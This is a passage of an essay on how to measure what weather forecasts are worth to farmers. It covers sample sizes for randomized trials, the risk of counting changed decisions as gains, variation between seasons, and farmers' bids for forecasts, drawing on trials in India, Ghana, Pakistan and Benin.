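n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD of profit / gain in profit)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. If the standard deviation of profit equals average profit and the forecast raises profit by 5%, the last bracket is 20² = 400, and each group needs about 6,300 farmers.

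Researchers need a larger sample if they assign forecasts to whole villages instead of individual farmers. If they survey ten farmers in each village and a tenth of the variation in profit lies between villages, they need 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many farmers.

| Gain in profit | Farmers per group, picked individually | Farmers per group, ten per village |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,300 | 11,900 |
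| 10% | 1,600 | 3,000 |
| 20% | 400 | 750 |

The Telangana trial had about 500 households in each of these two groups. The Ghana trial had 2,160 in communities that received forecasts and 1,080 in those that did not. In Pakistan, about 1,400 farmers reported their profits, and the Benin trial had 331 farmers in total. None of these trials could reliably detect a 10% gain.

The table also understates the number of farmers needed. The standard error in Telangana implies that the standard deviation of profit there was roughly twice the average, which makes every number in the table four times larger. Detecting a 5% gain would then take about 48,000 farmers per group. Such a gain would be worth about $49 a year to a Telangana farm, and no trial so far would have detected it.

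### When a changed decision is a mistake

The argument's main weakness is that farmers also change their decisions after bad forecasts. Suppose the forecast gives a 50% chance of drought, but drought follows only one in ten of its warnings. The farmer switches seed as before, but in those years she averages $74.50 instead of $90, and her score is also lower. Researchers who only counted switches could not tell this forecast from the good one.

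Many farmers rely on poor information. According to the plan for the Telangana trial, many turn to astrologers for the monsoon date, and in a 2021 phone pilot the researchers found that farmers' existing sources had been right only 16% of the time. A farmer who plants on an astrologer's date has also changed her decision in response to a forecast. Official forecasts can also be unreliable, as Weisheimer and Palmer found for ECMWF's seasonal forecasts in some regions.

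Researchers can, however, check reliability without involving farmers, by comparing past forecasts with rain gauges. Aitken and colleagues did this for their blended forecast over 39 seasons, far more than any trial could cover. This check works well for daily rain and monsoon onset but less well for seasonal forecasts, which offer fewer past cases.

Rain gauges can't show whether farmers understood the forecast or, for example, mistook a high chance of rain for heavy rain. In their proposal for forecast standards, Aitken and colleagues ask forecasters to name at least one valuable decision that the forecast could change at its lead time, ideally with evidence from agronomy, past experiments or farmers themselves. Researchers could also write down beforehand which way the decision should change, and count a change in the other direction against the forecast. This seems the best practical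 safeguard, but it gives up part of the appeal of Proposition 5, which didn't require anyone to know what farmers ought to do.

Farmers who understand a forecast can still respond badly to it, as some in Ghana may have done by applying fertilizer on days of light rain. Even when everyone responds well, the assumption that farmers don't affect each other fails if a whole industry receives the forecast. If we counted changed decisions, each of Lave's raisin growers would look like a winner, though together they would end up poorer.

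### Numbers of farmers and amounts of money

Even if all the assumptions hold, Proposition 5 gives a number of farmers, not an amount of money. A ministry choosing between forecasts, seed subsidies and irrigation needs to know the amount. The number of farmers who respond is a poor guide to it, because a farmer whose plan was already nearly right earns almost nothing by adjusting it.

Supporters can justify sending an existing forecast rather than nothing, because a text message costs so little that any real gain is worth it. That argument doesn't help a government decide whether to spend hundreds of millions on weather stations and research to make the forecast more accurate. Counting which of two forecasts changes more decisions wouldn't help either, because an overconfident forecast may well change the most.

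Another objection is that governments promise farmers higher incomes, and voters may not accept a programme that leaves average income unchanged or slightly lower. The fair response is to promise security as well, and then measure whether farmers get it. If forecasts protect families from bad years, families with forecasts should eat better, borrow less and sell fewer animals in those years than families without them. If researchers found no such difference after several droughts, it would be hard to keep justifying forecasts by farmers' aversion to risk.

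### More seasons and more places

Running trials for longer would address the problem in Proposition 3. The problem also arises outside forecasting and farming. Rosenzweig and Udry found that returns to small businesses in Sri Lanka and to schooling in Indonesia also vary significantly over time.

Measuring a forecast's value from yields and profits could take a very long time. In the seed example, the forecast leaves income unchanged in eight years out of ten, lowers it by $19 in one and raises it by $16 in one. Even with unlimited farmers, researchers would need about 240 seasons to estimate the average effect to within a dollar. Regions with unrelated weather count as extra seasons, so 24 such regions over ten years would be enough.

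A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes a shortcut that combines trial results with information on how often each kind of shock occurs. In the seed example, three seasons would be enough: one without a warning, one with a warning and good rains, and one with a warning and a drought. Weighting the three effects by how often each kind of year occurs gives the correct average of −$0.30. In a single place, though, researchers would wait about 15 years on average to see both kinds of warning year. Policies also change in the meantime, and the post notes that the wage floor created by India's rural employment guarantee alters the effect of better forecasts.

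Pooling existing trials is quicker than running a new one. The trials in Telangana, Ghana, Pakistan and Benin together surveyed about 6,000 households, roughly enough to detect a 10% gain in profit if the standard deviation of profit is no larger than its mean. It is probably larger. The four services also sent very different forecasts, so a pooled average would not describe any of them well.

Food spending is another option. It was the most precisely measured outcome in the Telangana table, and it reflects both farm and off-farm income. It still depends on the season, because a family that is better protected against drought won't necessarily eat better in a year without one. It can also rise when total spending doesn't, as seems to have happened in Telangana.

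### What farmers will pay

The price a farmer offers for a forecast can reflect every benefit she expects from it, including safety, in all kinds of weather. Researchers can find out the most she would pay by using a sealed price. She names her highest price and puts down the money, and a surveyor opens an envelope containing a price fixed in advance. She buys the forecast at the price in the envelope only if it is below her offer, so she has no reason to understate what the forecast is worth to her. The Telangana team planned a practice round with an item such as a bar of soap.

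The average bid there was $1.08 for the forecast and $1.29 for the insurance, which paid up to $190 if the monsoon was at least 30 days late. If the onset date follows a bell curve with the researchers' standard deviation of 20 days, that would happen in about 7% of years, and the largest payout alone would be worth about $13 a year. Farmers bid a tenth of that, so bids may greatly understate value. Fewer than 1% had ever heard of rainfall insurance, and many probably had little cash in May. Bids also give less weight to benefits for poor farmers, since a family with little money will offer less for the same benefit.

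A 2025 meta-analysis for sub-Saharan Africa pooled 20 studies covering 5,709 farmers in 11 countries. Some services sold only weather and climate information, and others bundled it with extras such as farming advice or market prices.

| | Share of farmers willing to pay | Average amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Weather and climate information alone | 48% | $1.38 |
| Bundled with other services | 86% | $13.70 |
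| All services | 75% | $8.11 |

The estimates behind these averages range from 66 cents to $171 a year, so the overall figure of $8.11 is a poor guide to what farmers would pay for any particular service. Most of the studies asked farmers what they would pay without charging them. The one study that used the sealed-price method, in Namibia, found an average of 80 cents, the second-lowest estimate. Bids in Telangana were close to that, but coffee growers in Karnataka offered more, about $3.60 a year.

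Even 80 cents is about 30 times the cost per farmer of producing and sending India's 2025 forecasts. If bids measure value at all, farmers value a forecast at more than it costs to provide. But a bid, like a changed decision, doesn't show that a forecast is accurate, since people also pay astrologers. In the African studies, farmers who thought the information was accurate were more willing to pay for it. That result comes from only four studies, and it concerns farmers' opinions of the forecasts, which may differ from how accurate the forecasts were.
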